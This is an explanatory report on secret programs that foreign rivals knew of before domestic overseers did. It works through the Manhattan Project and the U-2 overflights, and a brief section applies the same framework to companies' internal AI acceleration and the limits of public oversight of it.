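# Secret programs known to foreign adversaries but hidden from their own publics and legislatures

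## What it means for a secret to be known abroad and not at home

Soviet intelligence was following the American atomic bomb project before anyone briefed Harry Truman on it. Soviet radar later tracked U-2 spy planes for almost four years while nearly all of Congress did not know about the flights. The US government kept both programs secret to hide them from the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government came to know more about them than many of the Americans entitled to judge them.

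Asymmetric ignorance occurs when a rival knows more about a secret program than some or all of the program's domestic overseers. A rival here is the foreign state from which a government officially keeps the secret, and domestic overseers are the people at home entitled to judge or check the program. Asymmetric ignorance conflicts with the usual defense of state secrecy, because the rival already has information that citizens lack. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) describes protecting plans and weak points from adversaries as the quintessential reason for a state to keep secrets. He also observes that the foreigners whom a secret policy targets will often have a weaker claim to know about it than the average citizen has.

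### How the United States keeps secrets and checks them

Classification formally marks information as closed to people without authorization. Under an executive order that Barack Obama signed in December 2009, which appears in the White House's *21st Century Government*, officials choose among three levels according to how much disclosure could harm national security: Confidential for "damage," Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage." They may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or to spare an agency embarrassment. An unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so classified information about a program that a rival has discovered stays closed to citizens until an official lifts the classification or its term runs out.

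Compartmentation divides secret information so that each person, even one with a high clearance, sees only what the job requires. Under the 2009 order, the executive branch decides who has a "need-to-know." A few department heads may also set up special access programs for information under exceptional threat, with tighter rules and a reasonably small number of people admitted. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives monitors the whole system, but an agency head may allow only the office's director into the most sensitive of these programs. Compartmentation limits how much any one spy can steal, but it also excludes officials of the highest rank, so a spy inside a compartment can see more of it than a cabinet member outside.

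Congress's oldest way of overseeing secret programs is its control over spending. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." The U.S. House of Representatives, in *Power of the Purse*, cites that clause as a basis of its control over spending, and *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) calls this control perhaps the most important legislative tool Congress has. The clause also requires a public account of spending "from time to time," but Pozen cites a 1980 appeals court decision in which the judges concluded that the framers meant this phrase to leave room for secrecy about military operations. Control over spending also helps members oversee a program only if they know what they are paying for. If the program's cost is included in a larger item with a dull title, most members can vote to fund the program without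 having heard of it.

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, so neither existed when the bomb and the U-2 were secret. Today a president who wants a covert action must authorize it in a written document called a finding. The Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?* explains that the law requires him to report the finding to the intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin 2013) describes a 1980 law that lets the president limit advance notice of especially sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress if he judges this essential, so more than five hundred other members may know nothing about them. The "Gang of Eight" consists of the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

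### Deep and shallow secrets

The value of these checks depends on whether the people who hold them suspect that there is something to check. In a 1988 book about private law, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished between shallow secrets, which people know exist without knowing their content, and deep secrets, whose existence they don't know about at all. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what anyone said there, faces a shallow secret. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep.

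Pozen applied the distinction, first drawn for private disputes, to government secrets and found that it needed refining. People inside and outside a government may know different amounts about the same program. One office may know it well, another may have heard only rumors, and nearly everyone else may never have imagined it. He therefore treats depth as a matter of degree, judged by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they know it.

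The number of people who know a secret matters because each additional person may leak it, let something slip, or help others work out the rest. But a larger group of similar people adds little scrutiny. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House. He argues that telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome dramatically, because their main job is to enforce the law and they would probably object.

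How much people know is harder to settle, because the answer depends on how one describes the secret. In wartime, for instance, everyone expected the government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have expected an atomic one. Pozen therefore asks whether outsiders had meaningful notice. Published rules about what officials may classify give some notice, since citizens can at least argue about the rules, but they give very little when officials conceal something nobody thought the rules would cover. The test for timing is whether people learn of a policy while they can still affect it. If the CIA announced its plot the day after the prime minister's death, Pozen would still call it a deep secret.

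Shallow secrecy hinders oversight, but deep secrecy is worse because nobody can ask about what they do not suspect. A senator who knows that an agency is withholding a report can demand it, question the agency's director in a closed hearing, or hold up the budget until someone produces it. A reporter can start calling people, and a voter can punish officials who refuse to explain themselves. If nobody notices that something is missing, these legal powers still exist, but nobody has a reason to use them. In Pozen's words, the public's ability to oversee is "not simply inhibited but nullified" under deep secrecy, and only the good faith of the secret's keepers connects them to the people they serve. Daniel Patrick Moynihan made a similar point in his *Chairman's Foreword* to the 1997 report of a federal commission on secrecy, where he described secrecy as a form of regulation that governs what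 citizens may know without telling them what the rule covers. A cover story, a false public explanation prepared to hide a program's purpose, makes matters worse by supplying an innocent answer before anyone has asked the question.

Pozen accepts that some policies fail if outsiders get even a hint of them, and that deep secrecy can buy time and preserve surprise. He replies mainly that the keepers of a deep secret are badly placed to judge whether the gain is worth it, because they have cut themselves off from anyone who might disagree. He also suggests that deep secrets may be more prone to dramatic leaks, because an insider who objects has so few people to complain to. His example is Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who called the *New York Times* about a surveillance program of the George W. Bush administration. Such a leak may restore oversight, but it depends on one person's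 willingness to take the risk, and it may come after the decisions that mattered.

### Levels of knowledge and the knowledge lag

Pozen's questions measure how well a secret is hidden from the society in whose name officials keep it. They do not measure what a rival knows, so a program can be a very deep secret at home even when a foreign intelligence service knows a great deal about it. To compare what the public and the rival know across very different cases, this report adopts the terms below, which do not come from Pozen or from the wider literature on secrecy.

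Knowledge of a program comes at four levels: that it exists, what it is for, how large or advanced it is, and how it works. For any one level, the knowledge lag is

knowledge lag = date the overseer reached the level − date the rival reached it.

A positive lag means that the rival knew first.

Suppose a government lays a secret chain of underwater microphones to follow a rival's submarines. Crews on the rival's trawlers notice the cable ships in 1970, and its navy works out their purpose in 1971. In 1973 the program's managers brief a legislative committee on the whole program, including the engineering. The rival doesn't learn how far the chain extends until 1975, or obtain the design of the microphones until 1978.

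| Level of knowledge | Rival | Committee | Committee's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the program exists | 1970 | 1973 | +3 years |
| What it is for | 1971 | 1973 | +2 years |
| How large or advanced it is | 1975 | 1973 | −2 years |
| How it works | 1978 | 1973 | −5 years |

The rival knew of the program's existence and purpose before the committee did, but the committee knew its scale and method before the rival, so either can be said to have known first. Arguments over who knew first often arise because the two sides mean different kinds of knowledge, with one counting from a radar contact and the other from a stolen blueprint. The committee's lag also differs from the public's. If newspapers first report the microphones in 1985, the public's lag for existence is fifteen years, and its lag for method keeps growing as long as the design stays secret.

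The figures will rarely be this exact in real cases. Suspicion becomes knowledge gradually, and a report in an intelligence service's files may never have reached, or convinced, the leaders it was written for. The length of a lag is also a poor guide to the damage, because a few weeks can matter more than ten years if a decision is made in that time.

### Senior officials, legislators and the public

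"Domestic overseers" covers people with different powers, and treating them as one group makes the cases easy to misread. Senior officials outside a program can object to it, refuse it staff or equipment, or take the matter to the president. Legislators can question witnesses, cut off money and change the law. The public can vote, protest and sue, but only over programs it has heard of.

Venona, an American army project to break coded Soviet messages about espionage, shows why senior officials need their own column. Moynihan recounts who learned of it and when. From 1948 the army passed the results to the FBI, which kept most of them in its director's vault. That same year William Weisband, an American cipher clerk, told the Soviets about the project. The CIA did not learn that it existed until 1952, about four years after Moscow did. The decoded messages showed that Communists had thoroughly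 infiltrated the wartime Office of Strategic Services, which many people saw as the CIA's predecessor, and the army and the FBI were apparently unwilling to trust the new agency with the secret.

Truman may never have learned of Venona. Moynihan writes without qualification that nobody told him. Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, the official historians he quotes, are more cautious. They write that Truman either never received a briefing or did not grasp its significance, and they found no definitive evidence that anyone had told him. Even on their account, it is unclear whether the president ever understood that the project existed, though a Soviet agent had told Moscow about it.

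It also matters which legislators know. Briefing eight members of Congress is different from briefing two committees, and neither means that Congress as a whole knows. Pozen thinks the depth of a Gang of Eight secret varies from case to case. If the rest of Congress does not know about the program and the eight have no real means of challenging it, he considers the secret deep despite the briefing. If many members know the gist and the eight can press their colleagues' concerns, he considers it much shallower.

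### AI acceleration

The same vocabulary applies to secrets a company keeps. AI acceleration is faster progress in AI research that happens because AI systems do a growing share of the research. Models write code and run experiments for the people building the next model, which can then take on more of the work.

None of this requires a product that outsiders can see. In internal deployment, a company uses a model itself before releasing it, or without releasing it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, as saying that the Astra model raised productivity so much before its general release that OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by about six months. Outsiders heard of the gain because he chose to post about it. Some models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026)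 reported that staff at both companies had doubts about the safety of models their employers were holding back.

The signs of acceleration are also mostly internal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track things like how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and what staff report in surveys. It suggests that outsiders working from public sources start by estimating headcount and computing use. A private company also needs no appropriation for its research, so the legislature's oldest check, control over public spending, does not apply.

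A company can invite outside reviewers and still keep most of the key evidence from the public. METR, an outside evaluation group, saw extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The acceleration is therefore a shallow secret, since the public knows that it exists and roughly how large it is. A company that invited no reviewers and announced nothing could keep a much deeper secret, hiding even the existence of such an acceleration for as long as its staff kept quiet.

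## Spies inside the program: the atomic bomb, 1941–1945

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The Army took over the government's uranium research in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge that September. By the end of March 1945 the project had spent about $1.5 billion. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum he wrote to brief a new president, Groves (1945) counted some 79,000 workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated bomb-grade uranium. Another 6,500 people ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, and about 6,100 worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon.

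President Franklin Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy" in March 1942. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project. They set out to keep a deep secret. The historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Much Did Stalin Know?* that the American and British governments deliberately shut the Soviet Union out of the project from the beginning, although it was an American ally for most of the war. The Soviet Union was therefore a rival in the sense used here, even though American security officers worried much more about Germany.

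### What Moscow learned and from whom

Moscow first heard about the bomb from Britain, which started research more than a year before the United States did. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, secretary to the minister who oversaw that research, saw a high-level report confirming that a uranium bomb was feasible and told Soviet intelligence. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* dates the first leak to within days of the British decision to go ahead.

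News of the American work followed within weeks or months. The espionage historian John Earl Haynes tells the story in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017). Late in 1941 a physicist at Columbia University gossiped to a friend, a Communist doctor in New York, that the Nobel laureate Harold Urey was about to visit London to discuss an explosive of enormous power. The doctor told the New York station of the KGB (Haynes's shorthand for the Soviet civilian intelligence service), which forwarded the news without understanding it. A few months later Moscow informed the station that Britain, the United States and Germany were racing to build a uranium bomb, and ordered it to make the subject a leading priority. Moscow therefore knew of the American effort and its purpose by about the spring of 1942, before the Army had created the Manhattan District,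 the organization that gave the project its name.

Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, ran its own spies and told the KGB little about them. One was Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project at Columbia and later in Chicago. Klehr and Haynes (2023), in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, conclude that from 1941 he was apparently working with Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living in New York under a false identity. In March 1942 Hiskey told an old Communist friend that he was working on a powerful radioactive bomb. The friend was a KGB courier, and the KGB then tried for years to recruit Hiskey, although he was already working for the GRU.

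Nobody has established what Hiskey handed over in those early years. In a letter that reached Moscow on June 13, 1944, Adams described a bomb using uranium and plutonium, a project with thousands of engineers and technicians, and plants in New Mexico and (wrongly) Mississippi. The letter came with samples of uranium and beryllium and about 1,000 pages on film. In August the head of the GRU sent an official overseeing the Soviet bomb another 3,869 pages from Adams. Klehr and Haynes think Hiskey was the main source, though Adams had been visiting Chicago before Hiskey moved there and may have had another source as well.

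Soviet intelligence learned how the bomb worked mostly from people at the project's own sites. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist already spying on the British program, came to the United States with a British delegation in late 1943. From February 1944 he met a KGB courier, Harry Gold, and reported on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous membranes. He then moved to Los Alamos to work on the plutonium bomb, and the KGB lost touch with him for months because nobody had told it where he had gone. Russell McNutt, another KGB source, worked for the firm designing the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. George Koval, a GRU agent whom the Army had drafted and assigned to the project by chance, reported mostly on plutonium production and on the polonium devices that start the chain reaction.

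Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered to the Soviets while on leave in October 1944. In December he delivered an update on the plutonium bomb, probably the first atomic secret to reach Moscow from inside the laboratory. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, made models of the explosive lens used in implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium until it detonates. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg had recruited him by the end of 1944. A 1948 message from Moscow listed the fourth known source at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, under the cover name "Godsend," with Hall and Greenglass as a wartime source of vital information. His job suggests that he too supplied technical detail, but the message does not show what it was or when he passed it.

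This last level of knowledge was the most valuable to Moscow. Soviet physicists already understood the theory, as Haynes points out, but they lacked the engineering. The spies showed them which of the many costly methods the Americans had tried worked. This let the Soviet Union build its bomb, which it tested in 1949, faster and at a fraction of the cost.

These dates are the latest the evidence allows, and Moscow may have known more, sooner. Few GRU files have come to light, and historians still can't match some of the cover names in the Venona messages to real people.

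### How the money passed through Congress

At first, Roosevelt's officials paid for the bomb with money that Congress had voted for other things, such as the general funds of the Army Corps of Engineers. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a congressional reporter for the *New York Times*, reconstructs how that changed. By 1944 the officials feared that Germany might be ahead, and they decided that diverting funds was no longer enough and that they would have to ask Congress for money specifically for the bomb.

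They asked only the leaders of Congress. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went to the House leadership with Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. Marshall's presence made a great impression, and Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed Marshall could not attend the separate meeting with senators. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Senator Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" until that meeting.

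Stimson's group asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage questions about it. About $800 million for the bomb went into the 1944 military spending bill under the heading "expediting production," and members approved it without knowing about the bomb. The published report on the hearings disguised the item with a paragraph about the need to supply the armed forces with modern equipment. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who had questioned it.

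Accounts differ on whether seven or eight legislators knew, but seven is the better figure. In his April 1945 memorandum, Groves named the legislators Roosevelt had agreed to inform: Senators Alben Barkley, Elmer Thomas, Styles Bridges and Wallace White, and Representatives Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Groves was running the project and writing for the president about a year after the briefings, so his list is better evidence than later recollections. Congress had 531 members, so little more than one in a hundred had been briefed. The seven had learned only what Groves called the "general purposes" of the work.

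The secret nearly got out anyway. Rayburn, the speaker of the House, later told a historian that he had spotted one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him a good American would not write about it, and the reporter kept quiet.

Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, a Republican who traveled at his own expense to look for waste at military sites, came closest to uncovering the project from outside. The Army repeatedly refused to let him visit Oak Ridge and would not tell him why. On February 23, 1945, he wrote to Stimson about rumors that scientists had persuaded Roosevelt to back a scheme for "breaking down the atom," and that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year. Engel called such stories fantastic, though they were close to the truth about the project's purpose. He threatened to attack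 the project's budget and make the rumors public unless Stimson told him the secret. Wellerstein recounts that Stimson refused and Engel eventually gave in. Roosevelt approved a visit to Oak Ridge by Engel and a few colleagues but apparently died before it took place, and Truman had to approve it again.

### Truman as senator, vice president and president

Harry Truman had come across the project almost two years before Engel's letter. As a senator he led a committee that investigated waste in war production, and in 1943 its staff began asking about the Hanford plant near Pasco, Washington. Stimson telephoned him on June 17. According to the transcript, Stimson described the plant as part of a very important secret development and himself as one of "two or three men in the whole world who know about it." Truman told him he need not say more, and dropped the inquiry. By then, Soviet intelligence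 officers had known about the project for more than a year.

D. M. Giangreco, a former editor of the Army's *Military Review*, argues that the call disproves Truman's claim in his memoirs that he knew nothing of the project before he became president. Publishers Weekly's *Truman and the Bomb* summarizes his case. Giangreco is right that Truman knew something, since Truman learned in 1943 that there was a large and important secret at Pasco. Wellerstein adds that members of Congress who tried to audit the project, including Truman, had noticed growing sums under the puzzling name "Manhattan." Truman may have learned more through his committee. But Stimson did not tell him on the call that the plant would make material for a bomb.

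Truman became vice president in January 1945, and Roosevelt still did not tell him about the bomb program, even though his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had served in the small group that advised Roosevelt on atomic policy, beginning before the Army took over the program.

Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. That evening Stimson took Truman aside and told him the United States was developing an explosive of almost unbelievable power. The next day, the political adviser James Byrnes told him it might be "great enough to destroy the whole world," according to Truman's memoirs, as quoted by the historian Peter Kuznick. Nobody gave Truman details for nearly two weeks. On April 24, in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), Stimson asked for a talk on "a highly secret matter" and explained that he had held off because of the pressure the new president was under.

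Stimson and Groves briefed Truman the next day. The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most, according to documents Wellerstein published for *The Most Awful Responsibility*. In that time Truman had to take in a three-page memorandum from Stimson on the bomb's meaning for civilization and 23 pages from Groves on the rest of the project. Groves explained two bomb designs, the production plants, the spending and the schedule, with the first usable weapon due around August 1. Groves recalled more than a decade later that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers.

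The public learned of the bomb on August 6, 1945, the day of the attack on Hiroshima. The White House released Truman's statement in Washington at 11 a.m. while he was at sea, returning from Europe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006).

### The knowledge lags

Set side by side, the two timelines give the following dates, with each American lag in parentheses.

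| Level of knowledge | Soviet intelligence | Seven congressional leaders | Truman | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the project existed | Spring 1942 | 1944 (about +2 years) | June 1943 (more than +1 year) | August 1945 (more than +3 years) |
| What it was for | Spring 1942 | 1944 (about +2 years) | April 12, 1945 (about +3 years) | August 1945 (more than +3 years) |
| How large it was | June 1944 at the latest | 1944 (too close to call) | April 25, 1945 (about +10 months) | August 1945 (about +14 months) |
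| How the bomb worked | From December 1944 | No known briefing | April 25, 1945 (about +4 months) | Detailed design still secret in August 1945 |

The lags depend slightly on the starting date. Counting from Cairncross's leak in 1941 would lengthen the lags for existence and purpose by about half a year, but that leak concerned a British program. The short history *Truman Informs Stalin* dates Soviet reports on the American project from the summer of 1942, and counting from then would shorten the same lags by a few months. With either date, the lags for purpose remain positive for all three American groups.

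Truman learned of the method four months after Moscow did, and he knew less about it than that lag suggests. Moscow had specialists to study what Hall sent, and more reports were coming from Fuchs and Greenglass, whereas Truman's information came from part of one meeting.

### Did Stalin know before Truman?

People often say that Stalin knew about the bomb before Truman did. Soviet intelligence knew the bomb's purpose about three years before Truman, but whether Stalin himself knew before Truman depends on what his officials told him. Gordin writes that evidence from the Soviet archives leaves no doubt that Stalin knew a good deal by the summer of 1945, and that he was already building his own bomb in a project led by the physicist Igor Kurchatov. With that project and a stream of stolen American papers, Stalin very probably understood what the Americans were making before April 12, 1945,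 when Truman heard of it from Stimson.

The best-known evidence comes from the Potsdam Conference, where the Allied leaders met in July 1945. The first test explosion had succeeded in New Mexico on July 16. On the evening of July 24, Truman walked over to Stalin during a break, leaving his interpreter behind to make the moment seem casual. By Byrnes's account, Truman told him that the United States had developed a bomb far more destructive than any other and would soon use it on Japan. Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it, but asked nothing further.

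No transcript exists of Truman's conversation with Stalin, and the Americans who watched from across the room drew the wrong conclusion. Charles Bohlen, the interpreter, wondered whether the message had got through. Byrnes, by then secretary of state, decided that Stalin had not grasped its importance, and still thought so in his 1958 memoirs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, recalled that Truman never used the word "atomic" but that "we got the point at once." Molotov is a doubtful witness, since he also placed himself in a conversation that nobody else saw him join. Marshal Georgy Zhukov gave a more useful account, writing that Stalin took Molotov aside that evening and said they must talk to Kurchatov about speeding up their work.

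Stalin's remark about Kurchatov is much stronger evidence of what he knew than his calm in front of Truman. The remark makes sense only if he knew what kind of weapon Truman meant, but he would have looked just as calm if he had missed the point. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, reached a similar view two weeks later when Molotov told him, with what looked like a smirk, that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to. Harriman guessed that only the success of the July test had been news to the Soviets.

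Stalin had known the project's purpose for longer than Truman, but there is no good evidence that he knew more about the state of the weapon that evening at Potsdam. Truman had read Groves's full test report on July 21 and knew when the bombs would be ready.

Truman never accepted any of this, and in 1959 he insisted that Stalin had known "no more about it than the man in the moon." Yet Groves had reported to him in a memorandum on April 25, 1945, that the Russians had taken a strong interest in the project since early 1943 and had used espionage groups to seek details, while Army intelligence and the FBI watched them. Truman therefore had a written warning three months before Potsdam that Moscow knew of the project, but he either did not take it in or forgot it.

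### Why the barriers stopped legislators and not spies

Compartmentation worked well against people who asked questions openly. Truman's staff asked about Pasco and Engel asked to see Oak Ridge, and each request went to the War Department, which could refuse it. Legislators had no other way to learn about the project. They didn't work on it, so the need-to-know rule gave them no claim to information, and their power to investigate made them a greater concern.

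The spies did not have to ask for access, because each received it in the normal course of his work. Fuchs arrived as a member of an allied delegation. Hall's professors at Harvard recommended him, and the Army's personnel system sent Greenglass to Los Alamos because it needed machinists. Each saw only part of the work, but Moscow, unlike any member of Congress, could combine reports from a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist at Los Alamos. It could also check the reports against each other, since the three men did not know of one another's spying.

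Project officials also took risks with insiders that they would not take with legislators. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes a policy of weighing the danger a person posed against what he could contribute, because skilled scientists were scarce and Groves put speed above everything else. He ordered clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, despite his past Communist associations. Oppenheimer turned out to be loyal, and Haynes describes him brushing off repeated Soviet approaches. The chemist Hiskey, who proved disloyal, was hired even though former professors had told Army investigators he was "an out-and-out Red." The project needed scientists' skills to finish the bomb, but it needed only money from Congress, and seven members were enough to secure that.

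The same barriers divided the agencies hunting for spies. The Army did not tell the FBI about the project for a couple of years, and Soviet intelligence learned of it before the FBI did. When Martin Kamen, a chemist on the project, met a Soviet officer at a San Francisco restaurant in 1944, Army and FBI surveillance teams collided at the door because neither knew the other was following him. Haynes adds that both agencies ranked Soviet espionage below German, Japanese and Italian espionage.

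Security officers did have successes. They opened more than 1,500 leak investigations during the war, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). They removed Kamen, and they shut out a young physicist at Berkeley after an FBI microphone picked him up offering to help the Soviets. The KGB got almost nothing from inside the American project before 1944. In Hiskey's case, however, secrecy protected the spies. After investigators saw him with Adams in 1944, the Army called him up as a reserve officer and posted him to northern Canada. An investigator searched his luggage on the way and found seven pages of top-secret notes outlining the whole project. The Army could have court-martialed him, but it feared that a case would draw attention to the bomb. For the same reason, it did not want the FBI to charge Adams with espionage.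 As Klehr and Haynes relate, Adams escaped to the Soviet Union in 1946, and neither man was ever convicted of spying.

### The case for the secrecy

The people who designed this system aimed it mainly at Germany and Japan. They wanted to keep the Axis powers ignorant of the work, avoid spurring Germany to speed up its own, and use the bomb with maximum surprise. Against Germany they seem to have succeeded. Haynes knows of no successful German penetration of the project and describes German espionage in the United States as inept. The FBI had turned the Germans' radio operator into a double agent and decided what information his station could send. This is evidence that German spying failed, but it doesn't prove that nobody in Berlin suspected anything. There is even less evidence about Japan. Groves reported in April 1945 that Japan had no prospect of building a bomb in time for the war,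 but that doesn't show whether Japan knew about the American project.

The wartime case for keeping the program from the public was strong, because a public debate would have told Berlin as much as it told American voters. Rayburn's encounter with the reporter suggests there was also a case for telling only a few members of Congress. The success of Soviet spying does not defeat either argument. Project leaders assumed that the Soviet Union would eventually learn of the program, and a secret that one foreign state has discovered may still be worth keeping from two others at war with you.

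Project leaders also wanted secrecy because they were afraid of Congress. Wellerstein argues that Germany probably could not have stopped the project if it had found out, whereas Congress could have, by cutting off the money or forcing a debate. Project leaders were therefore guarding the program against the legislature's power to say no, which oversight exists to provide, and not only against foreign spies. The military argument for secrecy also weakened with time. On April 25, 1945, Groves told Truman that there no longer seemed any possibility of a German atomic bomb in the war. From then on, the wartime case for secrecy rested mainly on surprising Japan.

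None of these arguments explains why Truman was not told about the program while he was vice president. He might have had to take command at any moment, and telling one more person would have added very little risk.

### What the late briefing cost

Truman's ignorance did not delay the bomb, and the first weapon was ready within days of the date Groves had forecast. Despite his late start, he had time to ask questions, since more than three months passed between the April briefing and Hiroshima. His ignorance may not have changed the outcome either. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman never made the famous "decision" to use the bomb, because plans were already in motion and he left them alone. The Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) attributes the limited role Wellerstein describes to Truman's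 abrupt and late arrival in wartime diplomacy and command.

Truman may not have known that the first target was a city. On July 25, 1945, the day officials completed the order for the attacks, he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Many historians have thought he was deceiving himself or posterity, but Wellerstein thinks he meant it. In Wellerstein's view, Truman misunderstood a conversation in which Stimson persuaded him to spare Kyoto, and thought the alternative was a military base. In AIP's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein argues that Truman realized Hiroshima was a city only after the attack and had no warning that a second bomb would fall on Nagasaki. He acknowledges that most scholars disagree with him about the journal.

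On August 10, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people, including "all those kids." If Wellerstein is right, Truman stopped the attacks as soon as he understood what they did, after the Army had already destroyed two cities.

Truman's misunderstanding arose three months after his first briefing, when he had every right to the facts, so the date of that briefing does not fully explain it. Stimson and Marshall approved the strike order and may not have thought that he needed to see it, and he does not seem to have pressed them for details. A briefing in January would have given him twelve more weeks to learn what the plans involved, but only if he had asked and they had explained.

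## Tracked by radar: the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, 1956–1960

A rival may also discover a secret program by being its target. The Soviet Union needed agents in American laboratories to learn how the atomic bomb worked, but it could see the U-2 on its own radar. The U-2 was a light jet with very long wings, which Lockheed built for the CIA to photograph Soviet territory from about 70,000 feet, higher than Soviet fighters could fly. President Dwight Eisenhower approved the project in late 1954. He gave it to the CIA and its civilian pilots because he feared that losing a military plane deep inside the Soviet Union could lead to war. In the CIA's own history of the program, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992) count 24 flights deep into Soviet airspace between July 1956 and May 1960.

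### What the CIA expected Soviet radar to see

Eisenhower had doubts about the flights from the start. The CIA helped overcome them by arguing that Soviet radar might not detect the planes at all. It based this argument on weak evidence from a 1952 study of Soviet radars from the Second World War and 1955 tests with American radars. American officials did not know that Soviet radars were better than their own at detecting high-altitude aircraft.

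The CIA's scientific intelligence office corrected half of this mistake in a study published on May 28, 1956. It estimated that Soviet radars would pick up the plane at ranges of 20 to 150 miles and concluded that "detection can therefore be assumed," but it doubted that the Soviets could track the plane consistently. A radar operator who detects a plane knows only that something is there, while one who can track it follows it for most of its route, which gives fighters repeated chances to attack and diplomats a route to cite in a protest. The project's leaders seem to have paid little attention to the study and went on expecting the Soviets to get vague indications at most.

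The first U-2 to cross into the Soviet bloc flew over Poland and East Germany on June 20. Radar crews there detected it but estimated its altitude at only 42,000 feet. On July 4 another took off from Wiesbaden, in West Germany, and flew over Belorussia to Leningrad, and on July 5 a third flew past Moscow. Eisenhower ordered the CIA to stop the flights at the first evidence of tracking. Reports on the Soviet reaction took a day or two to arrive, and the first ones showed detection and failed interceptions but no consistent tracking, so the flights continued. By July 10 the CIA had made five over the Soviet Union. Analysts later found that the film contained tiny images of Soviet MiG fighters climbing toward the planes and falling away, which showed that Soviet air defenses could follow a U-2 well enough to attack it but could not reach it.

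### The protest of July 10, 1956

The CIA's *HSCA Request* (1978) includes a translation of a note dated July 10 from the Soviet embassy in Washington. The embassy said the first intruder crossed the border near Grodno at 9:35 a.m. Moscow time on July 4, then flew over Minsk, Vilnius, Kaunas and Kaliningrad. It had the dates and much of the routes right, and it correctly accused the United States of reconnaissance.

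The embassy misidentified the aircraft, however, as a "twin-engined medium bomber" of the US Air Force, probably because the Soviets took the U-2 for a Canberra, a British-designed bomber that had made an earlier spy flight over their territory. The embassy also didn't mention Leningrad or Moscow, and it understated how long the planes had stayed. It said the July 4 flight spent an hour and 32 minutes over Soviet territory, while *The U-2 Program*, Alexander Orlov's memoir of his service in the Soviet air defense forces, gives more than two and a half hours.

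The embassy counted two intruders on July 5, although the CIA sent only one plane over the Soviet Union that day, probably because the radar track was broken. Soviet operators reported losing the plane soon after it crossed the border, a track then led back west, and another appeared beyond Moscow. Pedlow and Welzenbach think the Soviets could not follow the plane near the capital and did not realize it had been there. In a 1958 analysis in the same CIA file, agency analysts suspected that the Soviets had dropped the track on purpose, to avoid telling their whole warning network that they could not stop an intruder heading for Moscow. The analysts offered this only as an explanation that seemed to fit the facts, but it would mean that Soviet commanders knew more than the embassy wrote down.

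This first protest was public. The New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1956) reported that the Soviet ambassador, Georgi Zarubin, told journalists about it as he left the office of Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Moscow also complained to the president of the UN Security Council in its *Letter dated 12 July 1956* (1956). The State Department replied on July 19 that no American "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union on the days in question. This was literally true, because the U-2 belonged to the CIA, but it misled anyone who did not know that the CIA had such planes.

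Newspaper readers had therefore seen both the charge and their government's denial in 1956. The flights were a shallower secret than the atomic bomb had been, because a suspicious legislator could ask about the charge.

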